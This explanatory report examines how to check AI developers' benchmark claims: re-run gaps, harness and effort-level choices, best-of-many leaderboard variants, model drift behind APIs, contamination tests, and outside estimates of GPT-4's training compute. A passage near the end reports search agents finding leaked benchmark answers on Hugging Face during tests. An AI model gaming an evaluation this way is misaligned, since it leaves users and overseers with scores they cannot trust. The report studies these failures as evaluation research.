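When a re-run score differs from the reported one by more than chance is likely to explain, the cause is usually the evaluation settings. Anthropic reported 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model of October 2024, and Epoch AI measured 55 per cent with a standard error of 3 points. If Anthropic's figure was about as uncertain, the 10-point gap is more than twice its standard error of roughly 4 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different evaluation settings but could not say which, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and the temperature.

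### The wrong comparison group: GPT-4 and the bar exam

A re-run can reproduce a reported score even when the claim based on that score is misleading. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) checked GPT-4's score of 298 on the simulated bar exam separately from OpenAI's claim that this score put it in the top 10 per cent.

Half of the American bar exam is multiple choice. Researchers at Casetext and Stanford had run the simulated exam for OpenAI and documented their prompts and settings, so Martínez could buy the official questions and follow the same steps. Over 50 runs, GPT-4 answered 75.6 per cent correctly, against 75.7 per cent in the original. When he changed the prompt to a bare request to answer the question, GPT-4 scored 70.9 per cent, and with worked examples and the best settings it scored 79.5 per cent. Without the original prompts, a checker could easily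 have got a score four or five points above or below the reported one.

The percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on the bar exam is less well supported than the score. The exam's administrators publish no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. A score of 298 is near the 90th percentile on a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates.

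| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th |
| All first-time test-takers | 62nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th |

Martínez calculated the last two figures from a model of the scores. He assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, and he worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. His conversion table implies a standard deviation of about 35 points, which puts 298 about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, higher than 62 per cent of candidates. About 31 per cent of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of the 69 per cent who pass, GPT-4 therefore beats 31 in 69, or 45 per cent. (His abstract has 48th instead, which is the table's value for a score of 300.)

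The essay half of the score is less certain than the multiple-choice half. Martínez pointed out that the original graders had no official marking scheme, weren't trained as bar examiners and did not grade blind at first. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion about the rank. His estimates for first-timers depend on his assumptions, but the 68th percentile comes directly from an official chart for July. July is the fairer comparison, because few people who read "top 10 per cent of test-takers" would picture a group in which most had failed the last time.

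### A different model or more computing: o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath (The Decoder), while older models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2 per cent (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders could not re-run the test because OpenAI had not yet released the model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the institute could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 independently (The Decoder).

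After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10 per cent, 15 points below the score OpenAI had reported in December (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Chance cannot explain the gap, which would be about four times its standard error even if each test had used only 200 problems. But the model and the set of problems had both changed since December, and Epoch AI did not know how OpenAI had run its test.

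Glazer pointed out on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI's announcement had contained two scores for o3, one of 10 per cent or less and another of 25 per cent or more. He did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher score, but suggested it might have used extreme amounts of computing, extra tools or a majority vote over many attempts. Epoch AI's result for the released model is close to the lower score, so customers could roughly reproduce one of the figures OpenAI had published, although most people heard only the higher one.

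Results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, show more clearly what changed. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested an early version of o3 in December. Its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, gives scores of 75.7 per cent within a computing budget of $10,000 and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. In April, OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model. The released version scored 41 per cent at its low setting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. That setting may not have used the same amount of computing as the lower-budget test in December, so these scores do not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the budget. OpenAI could separate the two effects by running both versions under the same conditions, but outsiders never had access to the early version.

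These results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but they still matter for reading reports, because developers often announce scores before customers can use the model. Until the model is available, an outsider can only record the claimed scores and wait.

### A different variant: Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry statistical model to turn the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 17-point lead means winning about 52 votes in 100.

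After Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, reports accused it of publishing scores from an internal version instead of the public one. Meta denied this. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

An outsider cannot re-run an arena score alone, because it consists of other people's votes. The organisers could test the public version the same way, but their rules did not require the version on the leaderboard to match the public one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the arena also let a few companies test many variants under false names and publish only the score they liked. The paper reports 27 such variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out.

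Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even when all the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95 per cent margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and chance could easily explain the gap between the copies. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. A company that entered 27 identical copies could therefore expect its best one to score about 22 points too high by chance.

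In practice, the variants differ, so the company also gains by picking one that suits the arena's voters. Singh and colleagues tested this with two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, so it is weaker evidence than the nine models ranked between the two versions might suggest. Their simulation of the overall effect is hard to use because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

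Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this, and it doesn't affect the argument about picking the maximum score. They asked the arena to publish the score of every variant a company submits. Readers could then see whether a result was typical of 27 variants or the best of them.

### A different harness: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. On the day of Astra's launch, ARC Prize reported two best scores for it, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, on the same private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort:

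| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ in what information they carry forward. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to summarise the conversation when it grows too long.

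A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the settings used to run the test. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), two OpenAI employees examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When the employees kept the reasoning and used a summary instead of dropping old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced only a sixth as much text.

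The company concluded that evaluators should use the settings it uses in its own products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that models compete on equal terms. The adapter score is the right one for a customer who wants to know what Astra can do, because customers can use those features. Someone comparing Astra with another company's model needs to use the same harness for both. But even a shared harness may favour one company if it resembles the conditions in which that company trained its models.

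For a checker, whether a report names its harness matters more than which harness it used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed in its opening lines that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many people then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW traced the mistake and admitted making it too. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent. Astra's improvement was real and very large, but part of the apparent gap came from the difference in harness.

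The choice of effort level also affects the published number. OpenAI gave Astra 98.6 per cent in its draft announcement, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, but the published figure matches the result at high effort. According to a note in the announcement, the scores are "the maximum at any effort". Picking the best of six settings gained only about a point with the adapter, but with the Standard harness the setting alone could move the score from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent.

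### Whether the API still serves the same model

A careful re-run can fail because the developer has changed the model since the report. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June, about the level of chance, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task.

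Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study confused what a model can do when prompted well (capability) with what it does in response to a particular prompt (behaviour). Chen and colleagues' explanation partly supports the objection. They found that the June version responded less to instructions to reason step by step, so another prompt might have restored the old score. To show a loss of capability, Chen and colleagues would have had to search for such a prompt and fail to find one.

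After a model changes, an old prompt may stop working even though the model has lost no ability. A lower score months later is therefore weak evidence that the reported score was false.

A more direct approach is to test whether two sets of answers come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method that needs no grading and no access to the model's internals. The checker sends about 25 prompts to both a reference model and the API, and collects around ten answers per prompt from each. The answers vary even when the model is the same, because the software picks tokens partly at random, but the pattern of variation should match.

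To compare the patterns, Gao and colleagues line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token or character. They average this similarity over pairs of reference answers, pairs of API answers and mixed pairs, and combine the averages:

distance = (similarity within reference) + (similarity within API) − 2 × (similarity between them)

If pairs from the same source agree at 40 per cent of positions and mixed pairs at only 28 per cent, the distance is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.24. If both sources serve the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To test whether 0.24 could be due to chance, the checker can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times, compute the distance each time and count how often it is at least 0.24.

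In simulations, the test detected altered models in a median of 77 per cent of trials. The alterations included watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical trace in the text, and quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to save money. The test was weak at detecting the mildest form of quantization. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, using Meta's published weights as the reference. Eleven services differed from both the full-precision and half-precision versions of those weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and the team published its code. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies in the study. All of Together AI's services passed, and the paper discloses the connection.

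Closed models are harder to check this way because outsiders have no reference copy. The best substitute is an earlier sample from the same API, so it is best to collect answers on the day the report comes out. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a larger collection of this kind, with ChatGPT's responses to questions from 21 benchmarks recorded every month and a smaller set every day. Outsiders can use such a record to detect changes to the service since launch, but not to determine whether the version on sale at launch was the one in the report.

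Neither outcome of the test is conclusive. A difference does not mean that the model has become worse, since Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between their distance measure and accuracy on programming problems. Daily testing at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce one or two false alarms a month. A pass proves little about prompts that the checker did not try. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and warns against treating a pass as proof that a service provides the model it claims to.

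### What a matching score leaves open

A matching re-run shows that the score is repeatable under the stated conditions and that the report described them well enough for an outsider to follow. This rules out an invented figure and makes a lucky run unlikely. It does not show why the model scores as it does. If the test answers leaked into the training data, they help the model as much in the re-run as in the original.

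Training a model for a particular test can raise its score even if no test questions have leaked. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, and the version trained with 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. Performance on other tasks improved little. Anyone who re-ran ArenaHard on the second version would confirm the higher score and might wrongly conclude that the model had become better in general. A checker who suspects this should add a second test of the same skill with different questions.

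A repeatable score may also measure something other than what readers assume. Martínez's re-run confirmed GPT-4's multiple-choice result, but he doubted that multiple-choice questions resemble the work of a practising lawyer. The essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that a good share of FrontierMath's problems turned out to need few ideas and to be unexpectedly easy for AI. If so, a rise from 30 to 60 per cent could mean that a model had begun to reason like a researcher, or only that it had solved the remaining easy problems. Reading the problems and the model's solutions might show which, but Epoch AI has published only twelve of the 338 problems.

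## Testing whether the benchmark was in the training data

A model can get a high score because it can solve the problems, or because the questions and answers were in its training data and it memorized them. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data contamination, or train-test overlap. Outsiders cannot distinguish between these two explanations for a high score by re-running the benchmark.

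Suppose that a share c of the questions leaked, that the model gets all of those right, and that it can solve a share a of the rest by skill. Then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

If no questions leaked, a model that can solve 80 per cent of the problems scores 80 per cent. A model that can solve only 60 per cent gets the same score if half the questions leaked, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Readers can't tell these models apart by score unless they know c, the share of questions that leaked. Ignoring any help that the leaked questions give with similar ones, a leak adds at most c × (1 − a) to the score, where a is the share of problems the model can solve without a leak. If one question in a hundred leaked, the score therefore rises by less than a percentage point. A developer could resolve most of the doubt by publishing c.

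Benchmarks can leak into training data unintentionally. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes three routes. Developers collect training text from the web, where many benchmarks are public. Benchmark authors often take their material from sources, such as Wikipedia, that are already in the training data. And when evaluators send test questions through an API, the developer may store them and train a later model on them.

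### The developer's own check

A developer can search its training data for the test questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the questions and the pretraining data, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and searched the data for them. It counted a question as contaminated if it found any of the three.

A small change of wording defeats this check. One GSM-8K problem begins "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week" and asks how many pages he writes in a year. Without spaces and symbols, the whole problem has 80 characters, and "friends" takes up characters 36 to 42, so every 50-character string from the problem includes that word. If the training data contained the same problem with "cousins" instead of "friends", OpenAI's search would have missed it, although a model that had learned the answer would still benefit. The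 search would also miss a translation.

The check can also flag harmless text. OpenAI searched for the questions but not the answers, so a passage that an exam quotes from a well-known book could count as a leak. OpenAI acknowledged both kinds of error. It did not check the RLHF data, reasoning that this dataset was far smaller than the pretraining data and unlikely to contain any particular question.

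The results were mostly reassuring. OpenAI flagged about 0.6 per cent of MMLU and 1 per cent of GSM-8K as overlapping with its training data, too little to matter much if the search was accurate. It flagged 25 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. GPT-4 scored 67 per cent on all of HumanEval and 65.6 per cent on the unflagged part. If it had solved every flagged problem, it would have scored about 74 per cent overall.

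On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4 answered 64 per cent of the flagged multiple-choice questions correctly and 84 per cent of the others. Having seen a question is unlikely to make it harder, so the flagged questions were probably harder already. All such comparisons have this weakness, because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. Equal scores on both could mean that seeing questions in training had no effect, or that it made up for a difference in difficulty.

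Developers also use different rules, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes. Most look for n-grams, runs of n words or tokens.

| Model | What the developer looked for |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Share of the test set's 8-grams that also occur in the training text |
| GPT-3 | Questions that share any 13-gram with the training text |
| PaLM (Google) | Questions with at least 70% of their 8-grams in the training text |
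| GPT-4 | Questions with any of three 50-character strings in the training text |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (Alibaba) | Training texts that share any 10-gram with the test set, which Alibaba then removed |

Overlap percentages are not comparable across these rules. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor called OpenAI's method superficial and suggested measuring similarity of meaning instead. That would catch many paraphrases, but, as they admitted, there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar.

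### How many developers publish the overlap

Most developers do not publish even a crude figure for how much of a benchmark was in their training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. Four developers had published their training data, so anyone could measure the overlap. Five more, including OpenAI for GPT-4, had published an overlap analysis or explained how they removed test questions before training. The other 21 reported scores on public benchmarks but did none of these things. The standard was low, since the researchers gave credit for any meaningful figure with a clear method and did not judge whether the method was good.

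The transparency index of December 2025 is stricter. It requires an overlap figure for every capability test a developer reports, and no company earned credit on this point. OpenAI would have failed a looser standard too, because it disclosed nothing about overlap for o3, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. It had published an imperfect table for GPT-4 two years earlier, so it had become less open on this point. A developer could earn the credit with one sentence on its matching method and one percentage per benchmark, neither of which would help a rival copy the model. Some laws require public summaries of training data, but those summaries don't have to include these percentages.

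### Comparing old questions with new ones

Without such figures, outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in the model's answers. The simplest method is to compare the model's scores on questions published before its cut-off, the date its training data ends, with its scores on questions published later, which could not have been in that data.

Shortly after GPT-4's release, the engineer Horace He tried it on problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the old and new problems were equally hard and GPT-4 could solve ten of the twenty, the chance that those ten would be exactly the old ones is 1 in 184,756.

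The method assumes that the old and new questions are equally hard, and problems written years apart might not be. Narayanan and Kapoor largely removed this doubt by comparing problems from the same year. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September, and contests are unlikely to have become much harder in a week. When given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest it came from. It had no internet access, so it must have memorized the link.

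This finding is about GPT-4's memory and doesn't show that OpenAI inflated its reported result. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on recent contests and reported a rating of 392, below the 5th percentile. The episode does show that a score on older problems would have been badly misleading. The GPT-4 report doesn't claim state-of-the-art results on Codeforces, although Zhang, Klyman and colleagues cite the episode as a case in which OpenAI had made that claim.

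A small gap between old and new questions is much harder to interpret. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. GPT-4 scored 0.338 on the 2023 questions, which it could not have seen, and 0.396 on the older ones. Slight memorization could explain the gap, but some of the older exams, such as the one from 2017, were also easier.

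The training cut-off may not be exact. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), which applied the method to Codeforces and the mathematical programming site Project Euler, notes that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on a small amount of later data. Post-training can also continue after the main text collection ends. If some "new" questions are in the training data, the gap between scores on old and new questions shrinks, and a checker may miss a real leak.

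New questions don't stay unseen for long, because the next model's training data will include them, so some benchmarks add questions at regular intervals. That costs money, and it makes a model's score this year hard to compare with an older model's score on last year's questions.

### Building a matching test

Most benchmarks have no useful dates, but researchers can write a new test that matches the old one as closely as possible. If a model does much worse on the new test, its score on the old one was too high. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations, did this for GSM-8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

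The GSM1k test has 1,205 problems. Writers saw three GSM-8K problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from AI. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the quality checks. The team then dropped 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM-8K, since models do worse with large numbers.

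The whole method depends on the match, so the team tested it in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM-8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM-8K problems and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new test was no harder and perhaps slightly easier.
- Two older models that the team considered free of GSM-8K data did about equally well on both.

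The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two scores near 80 per cent on tests of this size is about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a drop of 2 or 3 points but not one of 8. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new test. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

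Even the models with large drops had not simply memorised answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. A model that shows no drop may still have seen GSM-8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang, Da and colleagues think it more likely that strong models learn enough arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones.

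They also tested whether leaked questions had caused the drops. If so, the models with the largest drops should assign an unusually high probability to the text of GSM-8K. They found only a moderate link between that probability and the size of the drop, with a rank correlation of 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops did not assign the text a high probability. The Llemma models, whose training data is public and contains a few GSM-8K problems, showed almost no drop.

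A matching test also catches a developer that raised its score without a leak, either by collecting practice problems that closely resemble the benchmark or by saving many checkpoints and releasing the one that does best on it. This makes it more useful than a test for leaks alone, because readers care more about whether the score holds for new problems than about why it might not.

This method is laborious because someone has to write and check over a thousand problems for each benchmark. Once the new test becomes public, it stops being reliable because later models may have trained on it. The GSM1k results are from mid-2024, so they don't cover today's reasoning models.

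### Testing whether the model knows the order

A public benchmark's published file lists the questions in a fixed order, which is usually arbitrary. If a model assigns a higher probability to that order than to other orders, it was probably trained on the file. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

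The probability that a model gives to a long text is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm. Oren and colleagues cut the file into blocks of neighbouring questions. They calculated the log probability of each block in the published order, then shuffled its questions many times and calculated the average log probability of the shuffled versions. For block i, the statistic is

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled orders)

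If the model has never seen the file, these differences should average zero. With five blocks and invented numbers, the result might be:

| Block | Published order | Shuffled, on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −412 | −415 | 3 |
| 2 | −398 | −399 | 1 |
| 3 | −405 | −407 | 2 |
| 4 | −420 | −420 | 0 |
| 5 | −401 | −405 | 4 |

The mean difference is 2. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.58, so the standard error of the mean is 1.58 / √5 ≈ 0.71. The mean is therefore 2 / 0.71 ≈ 2.8 standard errors above zero. By a standard t-test, a model that had never seen the file would produce a result at least this high with a probability of about 0.02. With 50 blocks, as in most of the experiments, the same pattern would be overwhelming evidence.

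To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters and put known test sets in its training data. The test missed all three sets included once but detected every set included ten times or more, with p-values below one in ten billion. In a further experiment, it began to work reliably at about four copies. A developer that trained on a single copy of a benchmark would therefore probably pass, although a single copy seems to help a model very little.

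The team then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The strongest sign was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on a set of science questions, which is only borderline evidence because the team ran several dozen tests.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, reports very different results, with the test flagging every open model except the base version of Google's Gemma. These models may have seen the datasets, but a dataset's order is not always arbitrary. XQuAD, one of the flagged datasets, lists several questions in a row about the same passage. A model could assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one without having seen the dataset.

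Oren and colleagues guarded against this error by running the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical papers. If the test had flagged BioMedLM, the cause would have been the dataset's order. They also asked benchmark authors to shuffle their questions before publishing them and to announce the shuffling.

The test detects only verbatim copies in the published order. It would miss copies if the developer had shuffled the questions or trained on paraphrases. It also requires log probabilities for text that the checker supplies, which many commercial APIs don't return. Outsiders often cannot run the test on the models whose developers disclose least.

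### Testing a single text

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, so an obvious test is to label a text "seen" if its probability is above some threshold. This test can mislabel simple or common text, which is probable to any model. A well-known refinement therefore looks only at the least expected words in the text. A new text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability, and a memorised text contains fewer.

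Researchers need texts known to be in or out of the training data to set a detection method's threshold and measure its error rate. For a model whose training data is secret, some researchers treated old Wikipedia articles as "seen" and articles about events after the cut-off as "unseen". The methods seemed to work well on these examples, but the new articles also mention later dates and unfamiliar names. A method could succeed by detecting those differences and still fail to show whether the model had trained on a particular old article.

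*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) avoided the problem by using models with public training data. It compared texts the developers had used for training with texts held back at random from the same collection. In most settings the methods did barely better than guessing. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple programs could do better than the published methods on the flawed examples by using clues such as dates in the text, without ever consulting the model. A positive result from membership inference is therefore weak evidence that a text was in the training data unless the "seen" and "unseen" examples come from the same period and source.

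A cruder method is to give the model the benchmark's name and the start of a question, then check whether it completes the question word for word. A long exact match is strong evidence that the question was in the training data, and the test doesn't require log probabilities. Some benchmarks make this easier by including a canary string, a unique code, in every file. A model that can recite the code was probably trained on the benchmark, although the code may have been quoted elsewhere in its training data. Failure to recite anything proves very little, because models can benefit from text they cannot repeat exactly, and a developer can train a model not to reveal its training data.

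### Reasoning models and agents

These tests work only if training made the benchmark's text more probable. Pretraining and fine-tuning on written examples do this, but developers now also rely on reinforcement learning in which the model tries a problem and is rewarded if its final answer is right. This rewards whatever reasoning leads to the answer and does not directly make the question's wording more probable. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that earlier detection methods did not cover this stage.

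*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports tests on models that researchers deliberately contaminated. When they fine-tuned a base model on benchmark questions and then applied reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning hid the evidence of contamination. When they trained an already capable reasoning model on benchmark questions with worked reasoning, existing detection methods found little trace. A checker usually has only the questions and answers, not the unpublished reasoning the model learned from.

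One proposed test for contamination during reinforcement learning compares a model's original reasoning with the reasoning it produces when asked to critique itself. The two tend to differ less on questions from training, where the model tends to repeat similar reasoning, than on unfamiliar questions. The researchers tested this with mathematics and logic problems on models they had deliberately contaminated. It is unclear whether the test would work on a commercial model that hides its reasoning.

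Agents that can search the web can simply look up a benchmark's answers during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han and colleagues at Scale AI found that, for about 3 per cent of questions in three well-known benchmarks, search agents had found copies of the benchmark with answers on Hugging Face. When the team blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 per cent. None of the training-data tests would have detected this, because the answers need not have been in the training data. A checker should read the log of pages the agent opened. A report that gives a score for an agent with web access should list the sites the developer blocked and state whether anyone searched the logs for leaked answers.

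Coding benchmarks are especially likely to end up in training data, because many of their problems come from public software projects whose fixes are also public. SWE-bench Verified has 500 such problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and argued that the benchmark no longer measured progress in coding. The Decoder reported that the company found leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions.

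That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that had never seen these problems would probably fail many of them even with good solutions, so a score far above 84 per cent could be a sign of memorization. But OpenAI's models compete on this benchmark, and the company has a stake in whether it is retired. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, in 2026. No independent group appears to have repeated either audit, so readers have to treat these findings like any other claim by a developer.

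### Private tests and who can see them

Unpublished questions cannot leak into training data from the web. GPT-4's score of 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, came from a private set of questions. The model scored 95.6 per cent on public questions that OpenAI had kept out of training. Agreement this close is good evidence against a leak.

Keeping test questions private creates a different problem. As Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot inspect the questions and have to trust the organisation that holds them, unless it shares them with another trustworthy party. That means trusting it to write sound questions, grade the answers correctly and keep the questions from the companies whose models it tests.

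FrontierMath shows how difficult it can be to check whether a benchmark was in the training data. Epoch AI kept nearly all of the problems private, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3's score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the institute should have been more open with them, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

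There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, and the gap between o3's two scores has other plausible explanations. But a company that keeps a promise not to train on the problems can still have an advantage over competitors without access to them. If it can test its models on the problems whenever it likes, it can use the results to choose between checkpoints or training methods, as the GSM1k study warned.

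Epoch AI's remedy was to keep OpenAI from seeing the solutions to about 50 problems. If a model does much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, something is wrong. But with so few problems withheld, the comparison can detect only a large difference. For a model that solves a quarter of them, the standard error on 50 problems is about 6 percentage points, so even a 12-point gap between the two groups could be due to chance. Only Epoch AI can make the comparison, because no one else can test every company's models on the whole set.

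## Estimating parameter count, architecture and training compute from outside

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training compute, but figures for all three circulate widely, usually without a margin of error. People have taken them from leaks or inferred them from what any customer can observe, such as a model's speed, price and answers. Such estimates vary widely in reliability. Researchers once determined the exact width of a commercial model through its API, but the best-known estimate of GPT-4's training compute could be wrong by a factor of 30.

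### Training compute from chips or from tokens

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and by their speed:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach during training. They fall short of the peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large training runs. If a developer discloses everything except utilisation, and the run falls within that range, an outsider who assumes 40 per cent will misestimate the training compute by at most a third.

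According to figures that leaked in July 2023, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 per cent utilisation. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, as *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast from before the model's release, notes. Values near the middle of each range give

25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

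The alternative is to count six operations per parameter per token, as for GPT-3. GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks of parameters ("experts") and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters that a token passes through count. The leaked figures are 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens:

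6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

All the inputs to both calculations come from one leaked text, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Whoever compiled the text also seems to have calculated the utilisation from the other numbers. Utilisation is the number of operations the training needed, divided by the number the chips could have done at full speed. At full speed, 25,000 A100s could do 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days and 6.1 × 10²⁵ in 90. Dividing 2.18 × 10²⁵ by these gives 32 and 36 per cent, the two ends of the leaked range. The hardware calculation is probably the token calculation in reverse, so the two would agree even if the leaked size were wrong.

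### Where the GPT-4 figures came from

The detailed figures come from SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote on 10 July that the information came from "many sources". They put the details behind a paywall and named no sources in the free part. A day later, a Twitter user posted a summary and then deleted it. Thompson (2023), who tracks language models on the site LifeArchitect.ai, archived the summary.

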